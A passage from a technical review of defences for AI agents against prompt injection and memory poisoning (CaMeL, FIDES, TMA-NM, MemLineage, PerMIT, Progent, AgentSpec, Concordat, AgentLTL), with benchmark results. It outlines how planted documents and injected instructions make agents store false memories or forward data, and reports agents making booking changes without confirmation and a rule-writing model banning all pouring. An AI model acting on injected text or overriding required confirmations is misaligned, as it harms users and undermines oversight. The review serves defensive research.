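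Peters-Gill and colleagues also tested the designs on 949 injection cases per model, adapted from AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks. Across the five models, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and none with multi-CaMeL. Most of this improvement came from older models. Without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack and Claude Fable 5 resisted all but 1.5%. They warn against relying on these figures, because stronger attacks designed for particular models have succeeded against every frontier model in a large test. The guarantee therefore matters most where a single successful attack would do serious harm.

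CaMeL discovers a policy violation only when it reaches the offending call, so CaMeLoT checks the whole plan in advance. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security agent that needs approval before it disconnects a computer. If the plan omits the approval, CaMeL may complete a long investigation before it fails. CaMeLoT translates the plan into a finite-state machine, labels the arguments with where they came from, and follows every path. When a path breaks a rule, the privileged model receives that path as feedback and can repair the plan. CaMeLoT assumes a loop could run any number of times, so it may reject some safe plans.

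### FIDES

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the model choose its calls one at a time, as in an ordinary agent. The harness hides a tool result only if showing it would make the conversation less trusted or more confidential. The model sees a variable name in place of the hidden result and can use that name as an argument in later calls.

Suppose the user wants three emails summarised and the summary sent to a colleague on Slack. The model requests the emails and receives a variable name. It asks a quarantined model to summarise that variable, receives a second variable name, and sends the second variable to the colleague. Outsiders may have influenced the wording of the message, but the choice of calls and the recipient came from the user's request. A policy can allow that combination.

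Sometimes the model needs information from the hidden text. FIDES lets it query the quarantined model for an answer of a restricted type, such as yes or no, and enforces the type with constrained decoding. The label records the type, so a policy can accept a yes-or-no answer from untrusted text while refusing free text. An attacker may still control the answer, so such a policy is reasonable only if neither answer could do serious harm.

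Costa and colleagues prove that their label-tracking loop can enforce explicit secrecy, which means that confidential data never flows directly to a place where an outsider can observe it. The property does not cover what an outsider could infer from which calls the agent makes or when it makes them. Costa and colleagues argue that preventing such inferences would mean forbidding almost any outward call after the agent had read something confidential. The proof also assumes that every tool result starts with the right label.

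With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection in AgentDojo. Without the policies, attacks succeeded against both FIDES and the simpler designs, so hiding text was not enough to stop them. With the policies on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent with GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1. With the policies off, its extra machinery lowered task completion by 6.3%.

### Memories that outlast the session

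Many agents store notes about users and past tasks and retrieve them in later sessions. An outsider's text can enter this memory in one session and influence a tool call weeks later, when the original document is no longer in the conversation. Labels that the harness discards at the end of a session cannot prevent this, and neither can type checks such as those on LACUNA's memory tool.

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with documents designed to make an assistant store a false memory about its user. When models managed their own memory, the rate at which they stored false memories about how the agent should act ranged from 6.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 97% for GPT-5.4. When the harness retrieved such a memory for a later request on the same topic, the agent acted on it in 60% to 89% of tests, depending on the model. When a separate program managed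 the memory, the whole attack, from storing the memory to acting on it, succeeded in 3% to 66% of tests with related requests and in at most 5% with unrelated ones.

Warnings in the prompt helped unevenly. One optimised warning reduced the rate at which Kimi-K2.6 stored false memories about the user's preferences and beliefs to 6.2%, but attacks adapted to the warning raised the rate to 64.6%. The same warning kept the rate at zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro under adapted attacks. These results suggest that well-trained models can resist a good deal of memory poisoning, but developers can't rely on that resistance.

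### How untrusted text loses its label

Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, argues that most defences judge a memory by something an attacker can change: its content, or the record of what it was derived from. Louck identifies three ways in which untrusted text can come to look trustworthy:

- **Summary:** the agent rewrites a web page as a note in its own words, and the link to the page disappears.
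- **Echo:** a trusted tool returns text that came from an outsider.
- **False agreement:** an outsider plants several items that seem to confirm one another.

Louck's system, TMA-NM, instead records each memory's origin when the agent stores it. It determines the origin from the channel through which the text arrived, such as the user's prompt or a web page, never from the text itself. Anything derived from untrusted text stays untrusted, even if the agent rewords it. A tool's output is untrusted if any of its inputs were.

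The harness checks where data came from when the agent proposes an action with consequences, such as a payment. If the payee came from an untrusted memory, the harness allows the payment only if two independent trusted sources confirm the payee or the user gives a single-use approval for that exact payment.

Louck tested the argument with a model checker, a program that explores every state a system can reach. The system was small, with three memory slots, at most two sessions and a threshold of two trusted sources. For any gate that relies on content or derivation records, the checker found a harmful sequence in which the agent stores untrusted text, paraphrases it and acts on it. It also found a violation when Louck switched off the recording of origins. With the full construction, none of the 3,270 reachable states broke the security rule.

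The small model is enough for the negative results, since one harmful sequence refutes a claim of safety. It gives weaker support to Louck's claim that origins must be recorded at the time of writing, because the check shows only that TMA-NM fails without this step, not that every possible design would. For larger systems, Louck used the checker to show that no single step can break the rule, then argued by hand that this holds for any number of slots or sessions.

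All of this assumes that the recorded origins are correct and the trusted sources are independent. In a test where attackers controlled two independent trusted sources, 67% of attacks succeeded. The rule also covers only actions with consequences, so a false memory can still distort the agent's answers.

In Louck's benchmark with eight models, TMA-NM stopped all 192 attacks of each of the three kinds. A defence modelled on CaMeL and FIDES failed in 68% of cases, no better than no defence. But Louck programmed that stand-in to treat everything in memory as clean, which determined the result in advance. The result shows what happens when labels are lost between sessions, but does not measure how CaMeL would do if it stored them.

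TMA-NM allowed every legitimate action that two trusted sources confirmed, but it blocked all legitimate actions based on unconfirmed outside information until the user approved them. When Louck removed confirmation by trusted sources, task success fell from 96% to 77%, which is roughly the drop to expect if outside information can never lead to action. Nobody has measured how often two independent sources are available in ordinary work.

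### Signed entries and derivation records

A cryptographic signature can show who wrote a memory and that nobody has altered it since, but not where the writer got the information. If an agent summarises a malicious web page and signs the summary, the signature will still be valid.

*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) therefore combines signatures with a derivation record. Every entry carries its writer's signature, and a tamper-evident log stores the entry's fingerprint. The entry also lists the earlier entries that influenced it, with a weight for each. If an untrusted entry's weight exceeds a threshold, the new entry is labelled untrusted too. The agent can still recall untrusted entries, but the harness refuses sensitive calls that rely on them.

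Ouyang and Hou prove that an untrusted label persists through any chain of entries in which every weight stays above the threshold. The theorem does not ensure that the weights are right. A second language model may have to estimate them, and an estimate below the threshold breaks the chain. In one simulation where the estimates weakened with each rewriting, keeping the label through five rewritings required a threshold of 0.10 or lower, though 0.30 would have seemed low enough in a test with a single rewriting. A low threshold presumably also marks more harmless notes as untrusted.

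MemLineage stopped all three kinds of attack in a scripted test without live models, while signatures alone stopped only one. In Louck's tests with live models, a MemLineage-style defence that trusted entries when their derivation was unclear failed against 78% of summary attacks and 74% of echo attacks. Distrusting unclear entries stopped the summary attacks but not the echo attacks, and it blocked every legitimate action whose source was unclear. Louck's attacks break the condition on which Ouyang and Hou's theorem depends, so the two papers do not contradict each other.

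*SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) also uses signatures, but limits the influence of each entry instead of tracing its source. The harness ignores entries without a valid tag from a server that holds a secret key. This reduced the success rate of attacks by someone writing directly to the database from 93–100% to zero. The check does nothing against a legitimate user who feeds the agent false information, since the server signs those entries too.

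For that case, SMSR answers each question several times from random samples of memory and takes a vote. In the main test it retrieved 20 entries, drew five of them for each of five runs, and had a judge model classify each answer as correct, malicious or neither. With one poisoned entry among the 20, the guarantee comes from a short calculation:

```
chance that one run includes the poisoned entry = 5/20 = 0.25
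chance that at least 3 of 5 runs include it
  = 10 × 0.25³ × 0.75² + 5 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75 + 0.25⁵ ≈ 0.104
```

Even if the poisoned entry misleads the model every time it appears in the input, a malicious majority can occur in at most 10.4% of cases. Sharma measured 8.0% over 450 trials. The bound rises to 40.2% with two poisoned entries and 68.4% with three. It also depends on the judge recognising malicious answers, and Sharma concedes that an attacker might learn to deceive the judge.

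SMSR needs ten model calls per question instead of one, and it lowered accuracy on ordinary questions from 90% to 85%. Despite its proof, its measured protection was no better than that of A-MemGuard, which has no guarantee and allowed 3.8% of attacks in the same setting.

Sharma also states a theorem that no filter judging entries only by their content can guarantee protection against an attacker who adapts to it. The proof, however, only constructs a false but fluent entry that passes tests of relevance to the question, so it would not apply to a filter that could recognise the falsehood. Still, the conclusion agrees with Louck's that a plausible false entry looks much like a true one.

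### A memory the agent cannot read directly

PerMIT, by Jiang and colleagues, applies CaMeL's division between two models to long-term memory. A protected model chooses the agent's actions and can change its plan as it goes. It can use memory only through seven operations:

- *Write* and *evict* add and remove entries.
- *Recall* returns readable text if the entry is trusted. Otherwise, it returns a handle, a reference that reveals nothing about the content.
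- *Fill* searches untrusted memory and returns only handles. A quarantined model without tools does the reading.
- *Crystallize* produces a summary in a fixed format, which remains untrusted.
- *Display* and *confirm* serve a gate, where a user or another model sees the exact value, its source and the user's original instruction, and accepts or rejects it.

Jiang and colleagues prove two theorems about this interface. Both hold for runs of any length and for any behaviour by the protected model. They also check the single-user versions in Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs.

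Under the first theorem, Action Integrity, each argument to a sensitive tool must be either something the user typed exactly or a value accepted at the gate for that tool. Acceptance is permanent and does not depend on the purpose. If a user accepts an address for the email tool, the agent may use that address in later emails without asking again.

Reasoning Integrity covers all of the agent's behaviour. Suppose two runs have the same starting point, user inputs and random choices, but completely different untrusted memories. If the gate displays the same things and receives the same decisions in both, the agent performs the same operations, makes the same tool calls and gives the same replies. Untrusted memory can therefore affect the agent only through what appears at the gate. This guarantee is broader than Louck's rule, which does not protect the agent's answers.

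Both theorems assume that labels reflect the true source, that stored entries do not change and that the gate displays values faithfully. Anything the gate accepts also counts as trusted, even if it is false, so security depends largely on who decides what the gate accepts.

Jiang and colleagues tested several kinds of gate with four models on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark in which a planted memory stays dormant until a later session. The ranges below cover the four models, and usefulness combines scores for seven memory abilities:

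| Memory system | Successful attacks | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval, no defence | 0–80% | 54–99% |
| PerMIT, gate accepts everything | 0–10% | 86–96% |
| PerMIT, gate always decides correctly | 0% | 86–96% |
| PerMIT, the agent's own model decides | 0% | 79–90% |
| PerMIT, a small model decides (Qwen-3.5-4B) | 0% | 50–80% |

PerMIT was more useful than ordinary retrieval for three of the four models, probably in part because it searches memory differently. For GPT-5.4, usefulness fell from 99% with ordinary retrieval to 86% with PerMIT, even when the gate made no mistakes. The small model blocked every attack but reduced usefulness further.

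The zeros in the table come from a fixed set of attacks. Jiang and colleagues have not tested attacks tailored to deceive the model at the gate or measured how much work the confirmations would be for people. In a simulated community of 120 users, each user had to give 38% fewer approvals when users shared them.

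## Experiments comparing rules in the prompt with rules in the interface

Experiments can measure how often an agent would break a rule without enforcement, which a proof cannot show. But most of them change something besides whether the rule is in the prompt or in the software, which makes it harder to tell what enforcement itself achieved.

### Tool descriptions in prose and as schemas

In *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, Sigdel and Baral (2026) tested only the simplest kind of rule, the format of a call. They wrote one specification for each tool and generated both a prose description and a schema from it, so the two versions contained the same information. A third version used the same schema but responded to invalid calls with an error message about the specific field that was wrong. In small troubleshooting tasks, the agent had to search logs, read metrics and configuration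 files, or patch code within 3, 5, 8 or 12 steps.

| Average per run | Prose | Schema | Schema with detailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid calls | 5.39 | 3.72 | 3.72 |
| Valid calls that failed when run | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| Semantic misuse | 0.93 | 3.03 | 3.03 |
| Tasks solved | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To count semantic misuse, Sigdel and Baral compared each valid call with a list of acceptable ways to solve the task. The count was higher with schemas, probably because schemas made more calls valid and only valid calls can count as semantic misuse, rather than because they made the model's choices worse. Invalid calls and semantic misuse together came to 6.32 per run with prose and 6.75 with schemas, against an average limit of about seven steps, so the model wasted nearly every step in both conditions.

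That model was a compressed version of Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters, far smaller than the models people normally use for agents. It attempted eight tasks and solved none, so the experiment can't show whether fewer invalid calls lead to more solved tasks. It also can't show whether detailed error messages help an agent recover, because Sigdel and Baral defined recovery as solving the task after an invalid call. They used three random seeds but deterministic decoding, so the repeats may have added little. They call the study a pilot and limit their claims to this one model. It does give some evidence that a weak model follows a schema better than the same rules in prose, and it clearly shows that an agent can make better-formed calls without solving any tasks.

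### Whether an enforced format makes answers worse

Constrained decoding would have removed the remaining invalid calls, but researchers disagree about whether it also makes models less accurate. The dispute began with *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), which found that strict formats could reduce accuracy on reasoning tasks but improve it on classification. Gemini 1.5 Flash did much better on one classification dataset when it had to answer in JSON, the format most tool calls use.

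When a developer turns on structured output, the prompt usually asks for a format and the decoder blocks any output that doesn't fit it. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured these effects separately by testing the same prompts with and without constrained decoding, on questions in mathematics, science and logic. Across six open-weight models and four formats, asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Most of the loss disappeared when the model could reason freely first and format its answer afterwards.

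Newer commercial models lost little or no accuracy when JSON was enforced. Claude Haiku 4.5 was 1.6 points more accurate than in free text, and Grok 4.1 Fast was 4.3 points more accurate. GPT-5.4-nano also performed well with JSON, but enforcing XML reduced its accuracy on the mathematics questions by 59 points. The loss of accuracy can therefore depend heavily on how one vendor implements one format.

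Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that enforcement itself is harmless under the right conditions, and give a short proof. Suppose the prompt is fixed and the model has already written its reasoning. At each step of the answer, the decoder removes the forbidden tokens and scales up the probabilities of the rest so that they sum to one. Let Z be the share of probability that the model gave to allowed tokens at a particular step. Then, for an answer of T tokens:

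```
P(correct answer, constrained)
  = P(correct answer, unconstrained) / (Z1 × Z2 × ... × ZT)
```

Every Z lies between 0 and 1, so dividing by it can only raise the probability or leave it unchanged. This argument holds only if the format permits the correct answer. It also applies only to constraints on the answer, and Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that constraints on the reasoning can help or hurt.

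Their experiments with eleven open models agree with the proof when the prompt and output format match. On a test of joining the last letters of several names, constrained decoding of the final answer raised Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy from 86.8% to 89.9%. Part of such gains comes from the scoring, which counts a correct answer as wrong if the software can't extract it. This scoring is reasonable for tool calls, which are useless if the harness can't parse them.

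*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), however, attributes most of the loss to enforcing the format rather than asking for it. Enforcing a grammar cut scores by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B, 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B. The proof allows for losses like these if the grammar restricts the reasoning as well as the answer. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) describes how this could happen in models with fewer than three billion parameters. A small model may need to write out its intermediate steps, and a rigid schema forces those steps into fields meant for other software to read. Measurement errors are also easy to make. An early and much worse figure for Qwen3-8B came from cutting off the model's reasoning.

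For stronger models, the effect on accuracy seems small. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models on 115 items with and without schema enforcement. Enforcement changed the share of correct values by −0.7 to +3.3 points. Oddly, it lowered the share of GPT-5.4's outputs that passed the JSON check from 86.9% to 80.8%. A valid format also implies little about whether the content is correct. All 21 models in the benchmark passed the JSON check more than 84% of the time, but none got more than 80.4% of the values right.

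Most of this evidence comes from single answers rather than agents that call tools in a loop. It suggests that strict tool calls reduce a current frontier model's performance only slightly, provided the model can reason before it writes the call. A developer who uses a small open model should measure the effect on that model first.

### AgentSpec

A schema can require a payment call to contain an amount and a recipient, but developers also want rules about which payments may go ahead. In *AgentSpec*, Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) write each such rule as a triggering event, a condition to check and a response. In their first example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. Bob is the user's son, but the agent might know of other people named Bob.

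```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". Before any transfer, AgentSpec runs a short Python function that checks whether the recipient is a family member. If not, it asks the user to confirm. A rule can also end the run, carry out a predefined action or ask a language model to reconsider the step. Asking a model to reconsider gives no guarantee, since it may make the same mistake again.

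Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules on three kinds of agent. A simulated household robot received dangerous instructions, such as to fill a mug with water and pour it onto a laptop. Without rules, it carried out up to 79% of them, depending on the type of hazard. With rules, it carried out none, and its success on safe instructions fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. One rule, which allows pouring only onto objects listed as safe to wet, covered 96 of the 250 dangerous scenarios. In eight driving scenarios, rules prevented every traffic violation.

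In tests with a coding agent, AgentSpec's rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs that the agent tried to run, or 79%. Wang and colleagues report that AgentSpec caught over 90% of risky programs. The share in their table reaches 91% without two categories in which the programs turned out not to contain the flaw that the instruction had asked for. After inspecting the flagged programs, the researchers let 58 of them run because they judged them harmless. By that judgement, about one warning in six was unnecessary.

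These experiments compare an agent with rules to one without. None tests an agent with the same rules in its prompt, so they cannot show how much of the improvement came from enforcement. The researchers wrote the rules from the benchmarks' own descriptions of the risks. The zeros show that the language can express these rules, but a developer without such a list would have to foresee the hazards.

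When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules instead, they caught 87% of risky programs and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. Some of the rules were too narrow, such as one that protected only the sensitive files it had seen in examples. Others were too broad. Told vaguely not to pour liquids where it would be unsafe, o1 banned all pouring, which would also stop the robot from watering a plant. The checks took only a few milliseconds, so writing good rules is probably a much bigger burden than running them.

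### Progent

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, use a language model to write a separate policy for each task. In their example, a user asks an agent to do whatever is on a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The list asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's Slack account. By the time the agent has read the emails, its policy comes to this:

```
allow search_emails   when sender = alice@gmail.com
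                       and subject = "TODOs for the week"
allow read_emails     when recent = 20
allow get_slack_info
allow send_slack_msg  when to = alice
```

Progent blocks every call that no rule allows. For example, if an email contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider, and the policy has no rule that allows sending email, Progent blocks the call. A policy can also contain forbid rules, which take priority over rules that allow calls.

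The policy has to change during the task, since nobody knew at the start that the to-do list would involve Slack. After a tool returns new information, the policy-writing model may propose an update, and the solver Z3 compares the new policy with the old one. If the new policy allows no call that the old one blocked, Progent applies it automatically. Otherwise, Progent asks for approval. Without approval, the set of allowed calls can shrink but never grow, a guarantee that Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement. Even if injected text fools the policy-writing model, it can't expand the agent's permissions without approval.

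With GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, Progent reduced the success rate of attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, another prompt-injection benchmark, it reduced the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many tasks as before. On ASB, Shi and colleagues also tested three defences that work through the prompt, which did little to reduce successful attacks: marking off the user's request, repeating it after each tool result, and telling the model to ignore all other commands. This is fairly direct evidence that enforcement worked better than instructions, at least for GPT-4o. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted most AgentDojo attacks even without Progent, which lowered their success rate from 6.8% to 0.5%.

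These low attack rates, however, show mainly that GPT-4o wrote sensible policies. The guarantee did not produce them, because Shi and colleagues simulated a careless user by setting the system to approve every expansion, and monotonic confinement offers no protection in that case. GPT-4o's first policy alone, written before the agent had read any outside text, reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo to 2.5%. Refusing all expansions lowered the rate below 1.0%, and having a person review the first policy and every expansion brought it to zero. That review may be practical, since only 6% of updates needed approval.

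Monotonic confinement also does not guarantee that the first policy was right. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), which reviewed an earlier version of Progent, raises this objection and notes that attacks on the agent's written answers remain possible. It also warns that injected text could cause an update to loosen the policy. The solver check prevents this as long as whoever approves expansions is paying attention. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, such as persuading a shopping agent to prefer one seller's product.

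### Concordat: offering only the legal tools

AgentSpec and Progent let the model propose any call and then judge it. Sikaroudi (2026), in *Concordat*, instead hides tools that are illegal at the current point in the conversation. Concordat is a Python library in which a developer writes an agent as a class, the usual way to bundle related functions in that language. Each function is a tool, marked with the state in which the agent may use it and the state that follows. From these marks the library builds a protocol. The example is an agent that handles refunds:

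| Current state | Available step | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Verify the customer's identity | Verified, or denied if the check fails |
| Verified | Propose a refund | Awaiting approval |
| Awaiting approval | A person approves or rejects | Refunded or denied |

On every turn, the harness works out the current state and sends the model only the tools allowed in that state. It allows one call at a time, so that each call starts from the state the previous one left. If the model tries to call a hidden tool, it receives an error and the tool does not run. The model can request approval, but only a person can grant or refuse it.

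Before any of this runs, Concordat checks that every state in the protocol can be reached from the start and has a path to a final state. This rules out dead ends in which the agent has no legal move.

Concordat also checks subclasses, which inherit an existing agent's tools and can add their own. A company might write a compliant refund agent and let its teams extend it. Concordat explores the new agent's possible runs, ignores steps that the original lacks, and requires the remaining steps to form a legal run of the original. In Sikaroudi's example, a subclass called FastRefundAgent adds a tool that leads straight to the refunded state. Concordat rejects it because the original reaches that state only through verification, a proposal and human approval. A subclass also can't turn a human decision into an automatic one. The check relies on the states that developers declare and does not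 examine the code inside a tool.

Hiding tools can confuse a model. In the first live run, a model treated an earlier result as unreliable because the tool that had produced it was no longer on the list. Sikaroudi then added a note to the prompt explaining that tools appear step by step, and ended each tool result with a list of the actions now available.

### The airline trial

Sikaroudi tested Concordat on the 50 airline tasks of τ-bench, the benchmark used for Agent-C. The airline's policy requires the agent to describe any change to a booking and get an explicit "yes" before making it. Both the standard agent and the Concordat agent have this policy in their prompts. The standard agent can use every tool at any time, while the Concordat agent can use the tools that change bookings only when the customer's latest message contains "yes", "yep" or "yeah".

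The simulated customers in τ-bench usually agree readily when the agent asks for confirmation. Sikaroudi changed their instructions so that they resist the first request, with a reply such as "I already told you what I want, just do it and stop asking." They say yes if the agent asks again, so an agent can follow the rule and still finish every task.

| Model | Agent | Tasks passed | Task-runs with an unconfirmed change | Unconfirmed changes |
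|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Standard | 112 of 128 | 29 | 50 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Concordat | 105 of 128 | 0 | 0 |
| gpt-4.1 | Standard | 20 of 50 | 13 | 26 |
| gpt-4.1 | Concordat | 22 of 50 | 0 | 0 |

The Haiku figures combine three runs of the tasks, excluding some attempts that Sikaroudi lost to a usage limit. With cooperative customers, neither agent broke the rule, and with Haiku each passed 44 of the 50 tasks. Testing only with cooperative customers would therefore have suggested that stating the rule in the prompt was enough to enforce it.

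The benchmark's scoring also missed most of the violations. In the first Haiku run under pressure, the standard agent made unconfirmed changes in 13 tasks and received full marks for eight of them, because the booking ended up as the customer wanted. In other cases, acting without confirmation caused errors. When one customer asked to downgrade a family's flights and then refused to confirm, the standard agent with gpt-4.1 created a booking that nobody had requested. The Concordat agent asked again, received confirmation and made the one correct change.

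Sikaroudi counts a change as unconfirmed if the latest message contains no "yes", and Concordat hides the tools under the same condition. Its results of zero unconfirmed changes therefore follow from the design, much as Agent-C's perfect conformance followed from its theorem. The definition is also crude, since "yes, but not that one" would count as confirmation. Sikaroudi raises both points and recommends a structured confirmation, such as a button, for real use.

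The count of violations by the standard agent is not circular in the same way. Sikaroudi read the customer messages that preceded 49 of the flagged changes. In 47 cases the customer had pushed back or said something that was not a confirmation. In the other two the customer had said "go ahead", which a more lenient reader might accept as consent. Accepting both would lower the gpt-4.1 figure from 13 tasks to 12.

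With Haiku, the Concordat agent passed seven fewer task-runs than the standard agent, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.17). In 13 task-runs, the standard agent passed and the Concordat agent failed. In 11 of those, the standard agent had made the change without permission, while the Concordat agent had transferred the customer to a human after repeated refusals. If a pass also required keeping the rule, as in Kamath and colleagues' measure of utility, the standard agent would have at most 101 passes and the Concordat agent would still have 105.

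Sikaroudi then switched the model to gpt-4.1 and told the Concordat agent that pushback is neither consent nor a reason to transfer the customer. Concordat passed two more tasks than the standard agent and transferred 7 customers, compared with the standard agent's 11. Since the model and the instructions changed together, it is unclear which helped.

A more serious gap is that the standard agent never received Concordat's extra instructions, which also tell the model to describe each change and ask for confirmation, so some of the difference in behaviour may come from that text. In the first Haiku run under pressure, the Concordat agent tried only once to make a change before the customer said yes, so the harness rarely had to reject anything. Testing a standard agent with the same instructions would show how much hiding the tools added. The trial is also small, with one domain, two models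 and a kind of pressure that Sikaroudi designed. I expect the violation rate to vary a good deal with the model and the customer.

### AgentLTL: a score for following a procedure

Many procedures have dozens of rules, rather than a single rule such as confirmation. *AgentLTL* provides a language for stating these rules, a score for how well a run followed them, and ways to enforce them during the run. The basic statements concern recorded calls: whether the agent called a tool, how many times, with which arguments, and before or after which other tool. The language combines these with temporal operators for "always" and "eventually", and with statements about every item in a list. For example, one rule requires every search to lead eventually to a citation, and another requires the agent to process every number that an earlier tool returned.

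Each rule has a weight, and the compliance score is the weighted share of rules that the run satisfied:

```
score = 1 - (total weight of broken rules / total weight of all rules)
```

A rule about the overall order of calls has weight 4, one about the number of calls has weight 3, and one about exact argument values has weight 1. In one published example the weights total 46.5, so an agent that makes every call correctly but breaks the overall-order rule loses about 0.09 from its score for that rule. The score is useful for comparing models, but a high average can hide a violation of the one rule that matters. In a clinical procedure, for instance, skipping a check for dangerous drug interactions might lower the score by only a few hundredths.

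The researchers tested seven models on twelve kinds of procedure, with loops, branches and lists of items to process. The tools only did arithmetic and had names such as "tool_a", so the models could not rely on knowledge of the subject. There were three settings:

- **No enforcement:** the agent runs to the end and the software scores the trace afterwards.
- **Block-and-warn:** the harness blocks a call that breaks a rule and returns a warning. If the model immediately repeats exactly the same call, the harness runs it.
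- **Soft-block:** the harness blocks such calls without that exception, and ends the run after three violations of the same rule.

Block-and-warn is not a guarantee, because a model can override it by repeating the blocked call. The models did this after only about 4% of warnings about arguments and 1% of warnings about order.

The table gives the compliance score and the percentage of correct final answers in each setting, in the order no enforcement, block-and-warn, soft-block:

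| Model | Compliance score | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 / 0.717 / 0.623 | 32.5 / 30.0 / 27.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 / 0.961 / 0.877 | 50.8 / 91.1 / 50.0 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 / 0.829 / 0.799 | 43.3 / 40.3 / 41.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 / 0.867 / 0.530 | 55.6 / 78.6 / 32.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 / 0.896 / 0.937 | 98.9 / 84.2 / 91.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 / 0.823 / 0.739 | 94.4 / 71.1 / 64.4 |
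| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 / 0.891 / 0.724 | 82.8 / 76.7 / 59.7 |

Block-and-warn improved compliance for five of the seven models. The researchers describe soft-block as the worst setting for four models, but in their figures it had the lowest compliance for three and the fewest correct answers for five.

They also write that block-and-warn improved accuracy for most models, but five of the seven gave fewer correct answers with it than with no enforcement. Average accuracy rose by about two percentage points only because Gemma-4-31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved so much. With soft-block, all seven models gave fewer correct answers than with no enforcement.

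DeepSeek-V4-Pro's results show that enforcement can reduce task success. Without enforcement, the model gave the right answer 94.4% of the time but satisfied only 15.3% of the checks on overall order. It reached answers by routes that the procedure did not permit. Blocking those routes raised its compliance but reduced its number of correct answers by almost a quarter. Enforcement did harm if the order was only a convenient way to get the result, but if the order was a safety requirement, many of the original successes should not have counted.

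Gemma-4-31B, by contrast, often broke the order and got the wrong answer, and a warning was enough to correct it. Soft-block lost much of that benefit because it ended runs that might have recovered. Agents thus seem to gain most from enforcement when they make mistakes they can correct and the harness lets them do so.

The score can also serve as a training reward. The researchers trained a four-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 on 300 short examples. Half of the reward came from compliance and the rest from correct answers and similarity to a reference trace. On the full benchmark, correct answers rose from 13.4% to 57.2% and compliance from 0.562 to 0.775, while the average number of calls fell from 50.5 to 9.1. The model also improved on procedures and tool names not seen in training. Because the reward included correct answers, the gain can't be credited to the compliance score alone.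 Such training does not replace a harness, but it makes violations rarer, so the harness would have less to block.

### Stopping in the middle of a procedure

When soft-block ended a run in this trial, the only loss was the answer, because arithmetic tools change nothing outside the run. Many real procedures make lasting changes before they finish. According to *AgentLTL*, stopping a multi-step transaction partway through can itself cause harm by leaving a system in an inconsistent state. Depending on the procedure, the right response may be to block the call, warn the agent, undo earlier steps or bring in a person. The trial tested only blocking, with and without eventually forcing the run to end.

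In AgentSpec's driving experiments, the rule that o1 wrote to prevent collisions made the car stop suddenly whenever it detected an obstacle within five metres. The hand-written rule responded to a vehicle within ten metres by adjusting the distances for following, yielding and overtaking. Both rules prevented the collisions in the test, but on a real road a sudden stop can cause a different accident. A rule that checks only the next action can easily miss this risk, because it counts doing nothing as safe.

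Concordat's check for dead ends helps with part of the problem by ensuring that the protocol always has a legal way to finish. But Concordat also limits how many tokens and tool calls an agent may use, and a run that reaches a limit stops where it is, even if the protocol still has a legal way to finish.

It also matters when the harness stops the agent. Blocking the first step of a money transfer changes nothing, but blocking the third may leave money withdrawn from one account and not yet paid into another. Stopping the agent is therefore a safer way to enforce rules that the harness can check before the first irreversible call. CaMeLoT's check of the whole plan could catch some violations at that stage. For other violations, developers need to decide beforehand how the agent should undo its work or whom it should hand the case to. Most transfers to a human counted as failures in the airline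 trial, but such a transfer may be the best available outcome when a procedure is half finished.

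## Experiments on reading code and simulation results through tools

An agent usually has to read code, logs or simulation results before it changes anything, and its reading tools affect what it notices. A better tool can improve capability (the agent solves more tasks) or control (the harness can check or restrict more of what the agent does). Nearly all the experiments below measure only capability, so the case for control depends mainly on how each interface works.

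### SWE-agent

In 2024, language models often struggled with an ordinary command line. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, gave GPT-4 Turbo commands designed for a language model instead. They tested it on 300 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark in which an agent receives a code repository and a report of a real problem, and must change the code so that a set of tests passes. The interface had three main parts:

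- The file viewer shows 100 numbered lines at a time, and the agent can scroll or jump to a line.
- The search commands list up to 50 matches. If there are more, the agent sees none of them and gets a suggestion to narrow the search.
- The edit command replaces a range of lines and displays the result. It also runs a linter, a program that finds mistakes such as syntax errors. If an edit would introduce a serious error, the command discards the edit and shows the model what went wrong.

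Yang and colleagues then changed one part at a time:

| Change to the interface | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 18.0% |
| Viewer shows 30 lines | 14.3% |
| Viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% |
| Search shows matches one at a time | 12.0% |
| No search commands | 15.7% |
| Edit command without the linter | 15.0% |
| No edit command | 10.3% |

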